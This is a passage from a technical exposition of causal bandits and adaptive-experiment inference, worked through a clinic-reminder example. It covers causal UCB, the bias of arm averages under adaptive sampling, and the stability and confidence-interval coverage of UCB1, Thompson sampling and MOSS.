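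The criterion applies to interventions that set a variable to a fixed value. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) notes that Lee and Bareinboim later extended their approach to variables that can't be manipulated and to mixed policies. Bareinboim and colleagues use "mixed policy learning" to mean deciding whether and where to intervene. In its extended form, the task also includes deciding which variables to look at beforehand.

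Choosing an intervention is harder when there are several outcomes, for example if the clinic wants high attendance but few complaints. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, found that an earlier extension of the criterion to several rewards was wrong because it accepted sets of variables that can never be among the best. They give a corrected necessary and sufficient condition. They also point out that comparing interventions in pairs isn't enough. In one example, three interventions have mean rewards of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) on two outcomes. Neither of the first two beats the third on both outcomes, but picking between them with a fair coin gives (0.25, 0.5), which matches the third on one outcome and beats it on the other. Their algorithm therefore drops an intervention only if some random mixture of the others is better.

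### Known graph, unknown probabilities

Causal UCB needs the distribution of the reward's parents under every intervention. In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026) assume that the learner knows the graph but has to learn all the probabilities. They rule out hidden confounders but allow contexts and variables that the learner cannot set.

Suppose age affects both the choice of treatment and the patient's health, and treatment affects health. Nobody can set a patient's age, so when applying Lee and Bareinboim's criterion, we have to treat it like a hidden common cause. The interventions worth trying are giving everybody the treatment, giving it to nobody, and leaving the decision to the doctors. But the learner records age and can adjust for it. The recovery rate if everybody got the treatment equals the recovery rate of treated patients at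 each age, averaged over the ages of all patients.

A patient who doesn't get the treatment still provides information about the distribution of ages. If the doctors chose to treat a patient, the outcome also helps estimate the recovery rate of treated patients of that age. The method keeps a probability distribution for each of these quantities, and after each round it updates every distribution for which that round provided evidence.

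Elahi and colleagues combine this with two ways of choosing an intervention. Causal Thompson sampling draws one complete set of probabilities and uses the intervention that would be best if they were true. Information-directed sampling instead weighs the expected loss against what the learner expects to find out. It chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of the interventions to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret of this round under } \pi)^2}{\text{expected information about which intervention is best}}.$$

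Suppose one intervention has an expected regret of 0.1 and provides 0.01 units of information, and another has an expected regret of 0.2 and provides 0.1 units. The ratio of squared expected regret to information is 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the second is the better choice despite its higher regret. Choosing the second with probability 0.78 and the first otherwise is slightly better still, with a ratio of 0.395.

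In simulations on three small graphs, with 500 runs each, information-directed sampling had the lowest cumulative regret, followed by causal Thompson sampling. Both did better than ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling. The ordinary algorithms received the same reduced list of interventions, so the further gain came from sharing data between interventions.

The theoretical guarantees are less impressive. The regret bounds still grow with the number of interventions, as they do without a graph. Elahi and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable in general, since a graph with a single arrow from a $K$-valued action to the reward describes an ordinary bandit problem. Their bound for information-directed sampling also includes an allowance for approximating the ratio by simulation. With three interventions and the 1,000 simulated draws per round they used, the margin of error for the information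 is 1.39, but the information itself can't exceed 0.69. The guarantee can therefore be uninformative in the settings where the experiments went well.

An optimal mixture can also make the data harder to analyse. It never needs more than two interventions, so all the others can have a probability of zero in a given round. Inverse probability weighting then cannot estimate the effects of those other interventions from that round's data.

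### Learning the graph during the experiment

An experimenter who doesn't know the graph could try to learn all of it first. But if there are no hidden causes, the best intervention always sets the reward's parents, so it is enough to find those. Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, do this by a random search. If the reward has at most one parent, the search works as follows:

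1. Pick a variable at random from the remaining candidates and set it to different values.
2. Record which other variables change, and whether the reward changes.
3. If the reward changes, the parent is either this variable or one that it affects, so continue among the variables it affects. If none of them turns out to be the parent, this variable is.
4. If the reward doesn't change, discard this variable and everything it affects.

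The algorithm repeats the search to find more parents, holding those it has already found at fixed values. It then runs ordinary UCB on the parents alone.

Konobeev and colleagues derive the exact expected number of variables the search must set. For a chain of 100 variables where the first is the reward's parent, the expected number is about 6.2, because each test eliminates many candidates. If the parent instead has 99 effects that don't affect each other, the search may discard only one variable at a time, and the expected number is 100.

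Each test also takes many rounds. The method assumes that setting a variable shifts the probabilities of everything it affects by more than some $\varepsilon$, and shifts the mean reward by more than some $\Delta$ if it affects the reward. The search then adds a term proportional to $1/\min(\varepsilon, \Delta)^2$ to the regret bound. For the chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, with both shifts equal to 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, this term is about 195,000, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee is not useful for a run of 10,000 rounds. But some assumption of this kind is necessary. Konobeev and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that without a minimum effect on the reward, any learner can have regret of order $\sqrt{nKT}$ with $n$ variables of $K$ values each, even if it knows that the reward has only one parent.

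UCB can also use backdoor adjustment. If $Z$ contains all the parents of $X$, the algorithm can adjust for $Z$ as it would for a confounder recorded in a log, so rounds in which nobody set $X$ can also contribute to the estimate of its effect. The bonus then has to depend on the number of observations for each value of $Z$. In last year's log of 10,000 patients, staff sent A to 4,000 reliable patients but only 1,000 unreliable ones. After adjusting for reliability, the estimate of A's rate is about as precise as one from 3,800 randomly chosen patients, so the clinic would need much less exploration. But if the algorithm hasn't yet learned that reliability affects the choice of reminder, it estimates A's rate as 0.62 instead of 0.5, and UCB's bonus doesn't account for this error. An algorithm that is still learning the graph should therefore rely on adjusted estimates only when it has good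 evidence that the adjustment is complete.

Linear models make an unknown graph easier to handle. Suppose each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. If we know the variables' causal order, we can regress each one on all the earlier ones, and a missing arrow appears as a coefficient near zero. With 50 variables there are at most 1,225 coefficients to estimate, however many combinations of settings are possible. If we don't know the order, interventions can reveal it, because setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

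The effect of $X_1$ on the reward is then the product of the coefficients along each path, summed over all paths. Errors compound along a path, so if every coefficient on a path of five arrows is 10% too high, the estimated effect along that path is 61% too high. Lu and colleagues instead use linearity to describe how the reward depends on parents that the learner already knows. With $d$ features, their regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, regardless of the number of interventions.

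### When the graph is wrong

The clinic's gains from causal UCB all depended on the assumption that reminders affect attendance only through whether patients open them. Suppose the clinic adds reminder C, which has a catchy subject line but buries the appointment time in the text. Because of the subject line, 90% of patients open it, but only 50% of those who open it attend. Of those who don't open it, 30% attend. C's true attendance rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48, the lowest of the three.

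Causal UCB pools everyone who opened any of the three reminders. Openers attend more often than non-openers whichever reminder they get, so in the long run the rule picks the one that most people open, which is C. New data don't correct the mistake, because if the clinic sends only C, the estimates approach 0.5 for openers and 0.3 for non-openers, which implies attendance rates of 0.42 for B and 0.48 for C. The clinic loses 0.12 attendances per patient, or about 1,200 over the whole run, compared with 1,000 if it always sent A.

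Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any number of arms, there is a problem in which causal UCB loses at least 1/120 per round in the long run, even if it is given each arm's exact effect on the intermediate variable. The rule requires a property they call conditionally benign, meaning that once we know the intermediate variable, the reward has the same distribution for every arm.

A hidden cause can break this property even if the wording has no direct effect. For example, organised patients may be more likely both to open messages and to attend. A catchy subject line would then also attract less organised patients, so the patients who open it would attend less often than those who open B. But a hidden cause that influences which reminder the staff would send is harmless as long as the algorithm always chooses the reminder.

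Bilodeau and colleagues propose a rule that starts by trusting the assumption and gives it up if the data contradict it:

1. Try every arm equally often, for about $5\sqrt{T}$ rounds in total. Partway through, check the supplied distributions of the intermediate variable, and replace them with estimates if they are too far off.
2. Before each later round, calculate every arm's index in two ways, with causal UCB and with ordinary UCB.
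3. While the two agree within a margin of error for every arm, use causal UCB.
4. As soon as they disagree by more than that, switch permanently to ordinary UCB.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order $\sqrt{|Z|T}$ if the assumption holds, where $|Z|$ is the number of values of the intermediate variable, so it doesn't grow with the number of arms, $|\mathcal{A}|$. If the assumption fails, the regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}||Z|}$. This is worse than ordinary UCB's $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, but the average regret per round still shrinks towards zero. In simulations, the new rule did as well as causal UCB when the assumption held. When the assumption failed, causal UCB's regret grew linearly, while the new rule's grew more slowly but stayed above ordinary UCB's.

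They prove that no rule can be optimal in both cases. If a rule's regret is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$ for every problem, then its regret is at least of that order in some problem where the assumption holds. To benefit from the assumption, a rule has to avoid testing most arms individually. But one of those arms might be the best because of a small direct effect, and the only way to find out is to test each of them many times. It is still unknown whether the $T^{3/4}$ can be improved.

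The fallback also reacts slowly. With three reminders and 10,000 patients, the constants in the published algorithm allow an arm's two indices to differ by about 1.2. In the example with reminder C, the difference for B reaches only about 0.36, so the clinic would never switch and would keep sending C.

Checking the assumption directly would work much better here. The initial phase gives each reminder to about 168 patients. About 101 of those who get B open it, and about 151 of those who get C do. The clinic can compare the attendance rates of these two groups of openers before it pools them. The rates would be the same if the assumption were right, but the expected rates are 0.8 and 0.5, a difference of more than five standard errors.

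## Measuring the bias of arm averages

The clinic could fairly compare the patients who opened B with those who opened C because its initial phase gave each reminder to the same number of patients, regardless of early results. An adaptive rule lets early results affect those numbers, which biases the arm averages, as in the earlier two-patient experiment. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example small enough to work out by hand.

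### Three patients

The clinic sends A to patient 1 and B to patient 2. Patient 3 gets whichever reminder did better, or A if they tied. With the usual rates of 0.5 and 0.6, there are four possible starts:

| Patient 1 (A) | Patient 2 (B) | Probability | Patient 3 gets | A's expected average | B's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends | Attends | 0.3 | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| Attends | Misses | 0.2 | A | 0.75 | 0 |
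| Misses | Attends | 0.3 | B | 0 | 0.8 |
| Misses | Misses | 0.2 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives an expected average of 0.425 for A and 0.54 for B. Both are too low, A's by 0.075 and B's by 0.06.

The third row causes all of the bias. If patient 3 always got A, A's average would be unbiased. The rule departs from this only when A fails and B succeeds, which has probability $(1-\mu_A)\mu_B$. A's average then stays at 0, when a second patient would have raised it to $\mu_A/2$ on average. Therefore

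$$\text{bias}_A = -\tfrac12\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B.$$

If patient 3 never got B, B's average would be a single outcome and also unbiased. In the third row, however, the extra patient lowers B's average from 1 to an expected $(1+\mu_B)/2$, so

$$\text{bias}_B = -\tfrac12\,\mu_B(1-\mu_B)(1-\mu_A).$$

The two biases don't cancel when we subtract the averages. The expected difference is 0.54 − 0.425 = 0.115 instead of 0.10, so the experiment overstates the effect of B even though it understates both attendance rates. It can also produce an effect where there is none. If both true rates were 0.9, A's bias would be −0.0405 and B's −0.0045, and B would look better by 0.036. With both rates at 0.1 the biases swap, and A would look better by the same amount. (Nie and colleagues give the correct formulas but describe these two cases the wrong way round.)

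### Why both averages are too low

Nie and colleagues prove that this happens under any rule with two properties. They call the first Exploit. Suppose the rule would choose an arm, given its average, its number of uses and everything else in the history. Then it would also choose that arm if the average were higher and nothing else had changed. The second property is independence of irrelevant options: when the rule doesn't choose an arm, that arm's outcomes have no influence on which of the others it chooses. If both hold, then at any number of rounds fixed in advance,

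$$E[\text{arm average}] \le \text{true mean}$$

for every arm. The two sides are equal only if the arm's number of uses doesn't depend on its own outcomes. With two arms, Exploit alone is enough.

Suppose A has had ten patients, and it is equally likely that eight or two of them attended. The clinic then sends A to 90 more patients after the good start, but to only 10 more after the bad one. In either case, the new patients attend half of the time. The expected average is therefore (8 + 45)/100 = 0.53 after the good start and (2 + 5)/20 = 0.35 after the bad one. The mean of the two averages is 0.44, which is below the true rate of 0.5 because the new data dilute the good start more than the bad one.

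The second property matters when there are more than two arms. It ensures that the algorithm pulls the other arms in the same order whatever A's outcomes are, so A's outcomes affect only how often the algorithm pulls A in between. The proof can then hold the other arms' outcomes fixed and analyze A alone.

The greedy rule, epsilon-greedy and UCB rules have both properties. Shin and colleagues replace the two properties with a weaker one they call optimistic sampling, which means that improving one of an arm's outcomes never reduces the number of times the arm is used. Thompson sampling with the usual Beta priors also has this property.

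Nie and colleagues simulated two arms whose rewards were normally distributed with means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 rounds the bias was −0.32 under the greedy rule, −0.25 under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and −0.29 under lil'UCB, a UCB rule designed for finding the best arm. These biases are at least as large as the gap between the arms' means. The bias was still −0.20 after 1,000 rounds under the greedy rule, which can abandon an arm for good, but it was close to zero in long runs under epsilon-greedy.

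The bias is the mean error over many repetitions, so an arm's average in a single run can easily be above the true mean. After 100 rounds with the same two arms, 64% of the averages were below the true mean under the greedy rule, compared with about 55% under lil'UCB and epsilon-greedy.

The size of the bias also depends on how much an arm's results affect its future use. Nie and colleagues ran lil'UCB on three arms and then increased the gaps between their means. The second-best arm's bias grew because a few bad outcomes now had more effect on whether the algorithm chose it again. The worst arm's bias grew at first, then shrank once the arm was so far behind that even good outcomes could not make it competitive again.

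### When the sign reverses

The theorem covers an arm picked in advance, at a time fixed in advance. Many analysts instead stop when the results look good, or report only the arm that won. Shin and colleagues show how these choices change the bias. It follows from their rule for an arm's expected total (its true mean times its expected number of uses) that

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{arm average},\ \text{number of uses})}{E[\text{number of uses}]}.$$

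Adaptive sampling makes the covariance positive, because arms that do well get more uses. Stopping on good results makes it negative. Suppose the clinic alternates between the reminders and stops the first time a patient who got A attends. A's average is then 1 if the first such patient attends, 1/2 if only the second does, and so on. Its expected value is

$$\frac{\mu_A \ln(1/\mu_A)}{1-\mu_A} = 0.69,$$

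although A's true rate is 0.5. Here a high average goes with a short experiment, so later patients never get the chance to dilute the good luck.

Choosing which arm to report causes bias even if the clinic fixes both sample sizes beforehand. With 50 patients on each reminder, A comes out ahead in about 16% of experiments. A normal approximation gives these expected averages:

| | A's average | B's average |
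|---|---|---|
| Experiments in which A is ahead | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Experiments in which B is ahead | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Over all experiments, the averages are unbiased, at 0.50 and 0.60. But the winning reminder's average exceeds its true rate by a mean of about 0.024, and the loser's average tends to be too low. The bias grows with the number of arms. If ten reminders all had a true rate of 0.5, the highest of their averages would be about 0.61.

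If the clinic then gives the winner to the remaining 9,900 patients and uses all the data, the winner's average becomes almost exact. The loser's average does not change, so it remains too low. Across all experiments, A's and B's averages are therefore each about 0.012 too low on average, as the theorem of Nie and colleagues implies.

The next table separates the three sources. Each row assumes that the other two decisions don't depend on the outcomes.

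| What the outcomes decide | What good results do for an arm | Bias of its average |
|---|---|---|
| Which arm to use next | Give it more uses | Negative |
| When to stop | End the experiment after fewer uses | Positive |
| Which arm to report | Make it more likely to be the one reported | Positive |

*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) adds a fourth source of bias, rewinding, in which the analyst uses later data to choose an earlier time to look back at, for example by quoting an arm's average from the day it peaked.

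When an experiment combines several of these sources of bias, the total bias can be positive or negative. In lil'UCB, outcomes affect which arm is used next, when the experiment stops, and which arm is reported. The algorithm stops once one arm has been used far more than all the others together, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average is too high in expectation, for any number of arms and any settings of the algorithm. A good outcome makes an arm more likely to be reported, and to be reported after fewer uses. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the arms' true means were further apart, because the algorithm then stopped sooner.

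When an experiment rejects an arm, that arm's average can be too low. In *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) describe a company that tests several prototypes. It adopts a prototype as soon as its average revenue crosses an upper boundary, and drops it if this hasn't happened by a deadline. Each prototype's average is too high over all possible outcomes, but too low among those where it misses the deadline, because with better luck it would have crossed the boundary.

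The same paper considers a test that alternates between two arms and stops when one has a large enough lead. Whichever arm the test favours, the observed difference is on average exaggerated in that arm's favour, whether or not the decision is correct. A clinic that stops early and reports that B beats A by 0.15 should therefore expect the true effect to be smaller.

### How large the bias is under UCB1

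An arm's average can be biased and still converge to the arm's true mean. The 2019 paper on consistency shows that it converges if the number of times the arm is used grows without limit. Growth in the expected number of uses is not enough. Under the greedy rule, A's expected number of uses keeps rising because the clinic uses A permanently in some runs, but in the runs where the clinic abandons A, its average is never corrected. UCB1 keeps using every arm, so its averages do converge.

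Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculate how fast the bias disappears in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*. They study index rules such as UCB1 and KL-UCB, but not Thompson sampling. They write $I_t(x, n)$ for the index of an arm with average $x$ and $n$ uses. They also require the rule to be stable, meaning that each arm's number of uses, relative to some fixed sequence, becomes predictable as the run gets longer.

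The bias depends on what they call the effective exploration rate,

$$\Gamma_t(x,n) = -2n^{3/2}\,\frac{\partial I_t/\partial n}{\partial I_t/\partial x}.$$

Suppose luck raises an arm's average by $1/\sqrt n$. The rule then uses the arm more, until the smaller bonus brings the index back to where it was. For this to happen, $n$ must grow by a fraction of roughly $2/\Gamma$, so when the rate $\Gamma$ is high, luck has little influence on how often the rule uses the arm. For UCB1, the formula reduces to $\Gamma = \sqrt{2\ln T}$ at the end of the run, which is 4.3 after 10,000 rounds and 5.3 after a million.

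Let $Z$ be the arm average's error divided by its standard error, where the standard error comes from the arm's actual number of uses as if the analyst had fixed it in advance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the arm's rewards and $m$ is the number of arms tied for best, then in long runs

$$E[Z] \approx -\frac{\sigma}{\Gamma} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for an arm that is worse than the best,}\\ 1 - 1/m & \text{for an arm tied for best.}\end{cases}$$

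For two tied arms with a standard deviation close to 1 (the theorem for UCB1 requires slightly less than 1), this gives about −0.12 after 10,000 rounds and −0.10 after a million. Halving the bias from −0.12 would take $10^{16}$ rounds. The expected error of the arm average is twice as large, about 0.23 standard errors after 10,000 rounds. The mean of $Z$ is smaller in magnitude because the arm is used less in unlucky runs, so the standard errors in those runs are larger and shrink $Z$.

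The factor depends on where an arm's extra uses come from. A worse arm's extra uses come from an arm used much more often, whose index hardly changes, so the worse arm's number of uses responds fully to luck. When two arms are tied, each one's extra uses come from the other, which raises the other's index and halves the response. For a single best arm ($m = 1$), the factor is zero because the arm already gets nearly every round, so luck can't change its number of uses by much in proportion. Wang and colleagues prove that its expected $Z$ under UCB1 is at most of order $\Gamma/T$, which is small enough to ignore.

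At the clinic, reminder A is the worse arm and B is the single best one. Attendance has a standard deviation of about 0.5, and UCB1 typically sends A to about 877 of the 10,000 patients. According to the formula, A's average will then be about 0.004 too low in expectation, while B's will be almost exact. The estimated effect would be about 0.104 instead of 0.10. This bias is small compared with the random error, since A's average has a standard error of 0.017.

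A worse arm's bias shrinks in proportion to one over its number of uses, so Wang and colleagues regard its small sample as the more serious limitation. Tied arms each get a constant share of the rounds, yet their bias, measured in standard errors, falls only as fast as $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$. When the tied arms have the same reward distribution, the difference between their averages is still unbiased, apart from any effect of how the rule breaks ties, because both averages are too low by the same amount. The bias does matter when an analyst compares one of these averages with a fixed standard.

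Suppose three arms have the same true mean, which equals a target, and an analyst tests at the usual 5% level whether one arm falls short of it. With normal rewards, a standard deviation of 0.99 and 1,000 rounds of UCB1, the leading terms give a false positive rate of 6.8%. After 10,000 rounds it is still 6.6%. The relative increase is larger for stricter tests, and a 1% test has a false positive rate of about 1.5% after 1,000 rounds. A test of whether the arm exceeds the target has a false positive rate of 3.2% instead of 5% after 1,000 rounds, so it also misses more real improvements. An adaptive trial might use the first kind of test to stop a treatment for futility and the second to declare it effective, so both errors would count against the treatment.

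In a two-sided test, these errors cancel to leading order, so the false positive rate stays close to 5%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval also keeps roughly its stated coverage, but the true mean falls above the interval more often than below it. With two arms with equal means, a standard deviation close to 1 and 10,000 rounds, the true mean is above the interval in about 3.2% of runs and below it in about 1.8%.

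A designer can reduce the bias by exploring more. Doubling UCB1's bonus doubles $\Gamma$ and halves the expected $Z$. It also roughly quadruples the long-run regret if any arm is worse than the best.

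## Checking whether ordinary confidence intervals hold

Under UCB1, the bias of an arm average makes the ordinary 95% interval miss more often on one side than on the other, but its total coverage stays near 95%. Under some other rules the total coverage falls too. The ordinary interval for an arm's true mean is

$$\text{arm average} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the rule used the arm and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. It has the right coverage if the standardised error

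$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(\text{arm average} - \mu)}{\sigma}$$

has approximately a standard normal distribution. If the clinic fixes $N$ in advance, the central limit theorem ensures this in large samples. A bandit algorithm chooses $N$ using the same outcomes that enter the average, so the theorem no longer applies directly.

### Why predictable counts are enough

Lai and Wei found a sufficient condition in 1982, now known as stability. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, state it for bandits. A rule is stable if, for every arm, there is a non-random sequence $n^*_T$ that grows without limit and satisfies

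$$\frac{N_T}{n^*_T} \to 1 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

The sequence can depend on the true means. The analyst doesn't need to know it, because the interval uses only the actual count.

To see why this works, let $\epsilon_t$ be the difference between the reward in round $t$ and the true mean of the arm used. Then

$$Z = \sqrt{\frac{n^*_T}{N_T}} \times \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n^*_T}} \sum_{t:\,\text{arm used}} \epsilon_t.$$

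Under stability, the first factor approaches 1. In the second factor, each error has mean zero given the history, because the rule chooses the arm before the outcome is observed. A version of the central limit theorem applies to such sums if no single term dominates and the sum of the terms' variances, each conditional on the history before that round, approaches a constant. Each use of the arm adds $1/n^*_T$ to this sum, so it equals $N_T/n^*_T$, which approaches 1.

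### Random counts that do no harm

Stability is sufficient but not necessary, as an example from Bibaut and Kallus shows. Two arms have the same mean. The experimenter assigns them with equal probability for $t_0$ rounds, then assigns the leader with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other arm with probability $\varepsilon$ for the rest of the run.

Suppose the clinic explores with 100 patients and sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Reminder A is equally likely to end up with about 8,960 of the 10,000 patients or about 1,040, so no fixed sequence can predict its count. A's average is still close to normal, because only about 50 of its outcomes influenced the count and they make up a small part of the average. Bibaut and Kallus show that the limit is exactly normal whenever exploration takes a vanishing share of the run. The clinic must keep using the trailing arm, though, because otherwise that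 arm's average would consist only of the outcomes that made it lose.

If exploration lasts for half the run, a fixed share of A's outcomes helps determine A's count, and the limit is no longer normal. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their formula implies that the true mean lies above the ordinary 95% interval in about 2.8% of runs and below it in about 2.2%. The total is still 5%, so an analyst who reports two-sided intervals would hardly notice the difference. We therefore can't judge from a proof of non-normality alone whether the interval is badly wrong.

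### UCB1

*Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) proves that UCB1 is stable, even when several arms tie for best. Tied arms end up with equal shares of the pulls because UCB1's bonus is larger than the random error in their average rewards. With rewards of variance 1, an average of $n$ outcomes rarely differs from the true mean by much more than $\sqrt{2 \ln\ln T/n}$ over a long run, while the bonus is $\sqrt{2 \ln T/n}$. A UCB rule of this form is stable if its bonus grows arbitrarily large relative to $\sqrt{2 \ln\ln T/n}$.

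The ratio of the bonus to the first quantity grows slowly, from 2.0 after 10,000 rounds to only 2.3 after a million. If both reminders had an attendance rate of 0.5, we could estimate the spread of the counts by finding where the two indices are equal. With 10,000 patients, A's count would have a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 820, or 16% of the mean. With a million patients, the standard deviation would still be about 13% of the mean.

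In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) describe UCB1 as nearly unstable in the worst case. They cite simulations in which the standardised error still differed substantially from a normal distribution after 100,000 rounds. This fits the slow decay of UCB1's bias.

### Thompson sampling with tied arms

Suppose every patient attends whichever reminder the clinic sends. With uniform priors, Thompson sampling's distributions are Beta($n_A+1$, 1) and Beta($n_B+1$, 1), where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the counts so far. The probability that A's draw is higher is

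$$\frac{n_A + 1}{n_A + n_B + 2}.$$

If patient 1 gets A, patient 2 gets A with probability 2/3, and the reminder that has been sent more often is always more likely to be sent next. After 10,000 patients, the number who got A is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10,000.

Ordinary attendance rates lead to similar behaviour. Chen and Lu ran 20,000 simulations of Thompson sampling, each with 5,000 rounds and two arms that both had a success rate of 0.5. The number of times the first arm was chosen covered almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000.

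Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain this with a version of the algorithm that draws from normal distributions. Each draw is centred on the arm average and has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With two equal arms, $t$ earlier rounds and $\Phi$ for the normal cumulative probability,

$$P(\text{next arm is A}) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_B}{t}}\,Z_A - \sqrt{\frac{n_A}{t}}\,Z_B\right).$$

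The standardised errors $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ don't shrink as data accumulate. If the counts are equal and $Z_A = 1$ and $Z_B = -1$, the next patient gets A with probability 0.92, whether there have been 100 patients or a million. Random errors in the averages therefore keep affecting the counts.

*Thompson Sampling: Precise Arm-Pull Dynamics and Adaptive Inference* (Han, 2026) shows that, for any number of arms, an arm's count becomes predictable if the arm is worse than the best or is the only best arm. The count of a worse arm with gap $\Delta$ approaches $2\sigma^2 \ln T/\Delta^2$. If several arms tie for best, each one's share of the pulls stays random, with a limiting distribution that depends only on how many arms are tied. The standardised error is asymptotically normal for a worse arm or a single best arm, but not for tied best arms.

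Halder, Pan and Khamaru illustrate the contrast in *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) with 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. When the arms' means differed by one standard deviation, both arms' pull counts clustered around their predicted values. When the means were equal, each arm's share of the pulls looked uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across runs.

### MOSS and its relatives

MOSS is a UCB rule whose worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, without UCB1's extra logarithm. Its index is

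$$\text{arm average} + \sqrt{\frac{\max\{0,\ \ln(T/(Kn))\}}{n}}.$$

MOSS's bonus falls to zero once an arm has been used in an equal share of the rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, an arm with 2,500 uses has a bonus of $0.83/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $4.3/\sqrt{n}$ under UCB1. If rewards have variance 1, this MOSS bonus is smaller than one standard error.

Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS is unstable when all arms have the same reward distribution. Suppose one of two arms gets low rewards by chance in the first quarter of the run, and its index drops just below the common mean. If the other arm's index stays above that level, MOSS uses only the other arm from then on, giving it at least three quarters of the rounds. The probability of this doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so each arm's share of the rounds can't settle at one half.

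Their proof extends to eight related rules with the same worst-case rate. They simulated all nine with two equal normal arms and 10,000 rounds, using 5,000 runs for the counts. The coverage plots show that the ordinary interval fell substantially short of its stated level under every rule. Because the arms were always equal, the experiments don't measure how quickly the problem fades as the gap between the arms' means grows.

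### Making Thompson sampling more optimistic

Halder and colleagues stabilise Thompson sampling by multiplying the variance of each draw by a factor $\gamma$ that grows slowly with the length of the run. In the formula for two equal arms, this divides the expression inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10.4$, the probability of 0.92 falls to 0.67, so luck has less influence on the next choice.

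Their proof covers at most two tied arms. Yan and Zhong extend it to any fixed number of tied arms and require only that $\gamma$ grows without limit, but much more slowly than $T$. They also prove stability for a second version, which leaves the variance unchanged and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\beta \ln T/n}$ to each draw, where $\beta$ again grows slowly. After running either version, the analyst can use ordinary arm averages and the usual confidence interval for the difference between two arms.

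Halder and colleagues tested coverage in 10,000 runs with four arms, two of them tied, and found that it closely matched every stated confidence level from 75% to 99%. Yan and Zhong tested it in 5,000 runs with six arms, three of them tied. Coverage under ordinary Thompson sampling stayed clearly below 95% at every run length they tried, while both optimistic versions came close to 95%. In a separate test of two equal arms at the 5% level, ordinary Thompson sampling gave too many false positives, while the optimistic versions gave about 5%.

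The regret bounds grow by at most a factor of $\gamma$ or $\beta$, up to constants. Yan and Zhong's default is $(1 + \ln\ln T)^2$, which is 10.4 for 10,000 patients. Suppose the clinic uses normal draws and the arm averages equal the true rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Ordinary Thompson sampling would then send A to about 180 patients, and the version with inflated variance to about 930. The loss rises from 18 attendances to 93, close to UCB1's loss of 88 in a similar calculation.

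The clinic could therefore get stability from UCB1 with similar regret. But UCB1 is deterministic, whereas the inflated version gives both reminders a positive probability. By the last patient, the probability of sending A is about 0.035, compared with 0.004 without inflation, so any later weighting of the outcomes is less extreme.

### Keeping the rule and changing the interval

Han leaves Thompson sampling as it is and replaces the normal distribution by the correct limit. There is no known formula for that limit with tied arms, but simulation gives its quantiles. For two tied arms, the standardised error lies below −2.57 in 2.5% of runs and above 1.90 in another 2.5%. Turning this around gives a 95% interval from

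$$\text{arm average} - 1.90\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N} \quad \text{to} \quad \text{arm average} + 2.57\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

(Han's displayed formula puts the two numbers at the wrong ends.) The interval extends further above the arm's average than below it because arm averages tend to be too low. If 2,500 patients got A and half attended, this interval would run from 0.481 to 0.526, while the ordinary interval would run from 0.480 to 0.520. Interpolating between Han's quantiles suggests that the ordinary interval contains the true mean in only about 90% of runs. The true mean lies above it in about 7% and below it in about 2%.

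Han compared corrected and ordinary intervals over 20,000 rounds, with two or three tied arms. The corrected intervals had valid coverage, while the coverage of the ordinary ones was well below the nominal level for the tied arms. But each experiment had only 100 runs, so an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is too large to show precisely how well the correction works.

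The analyst can use these quantiles only if they know how many arms are tied. If they don't, a cautious choice is the larger number at each end, 1.96 below and 2.57 above. The resulting interval is about 16% wider than the ordinary one, and in the limit it covers a worse arm, a single best arm and up to six tied arms. It has no guarantee when arms are nearly tied. The quantiles are also specific to normal draws. Han's theory covers many other distributions, but it requires the draws to keep the same shape throughout the run. The Beta draws that the clinic would normally use for attendance change shape, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them.

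### Stability and the best worst-case regret

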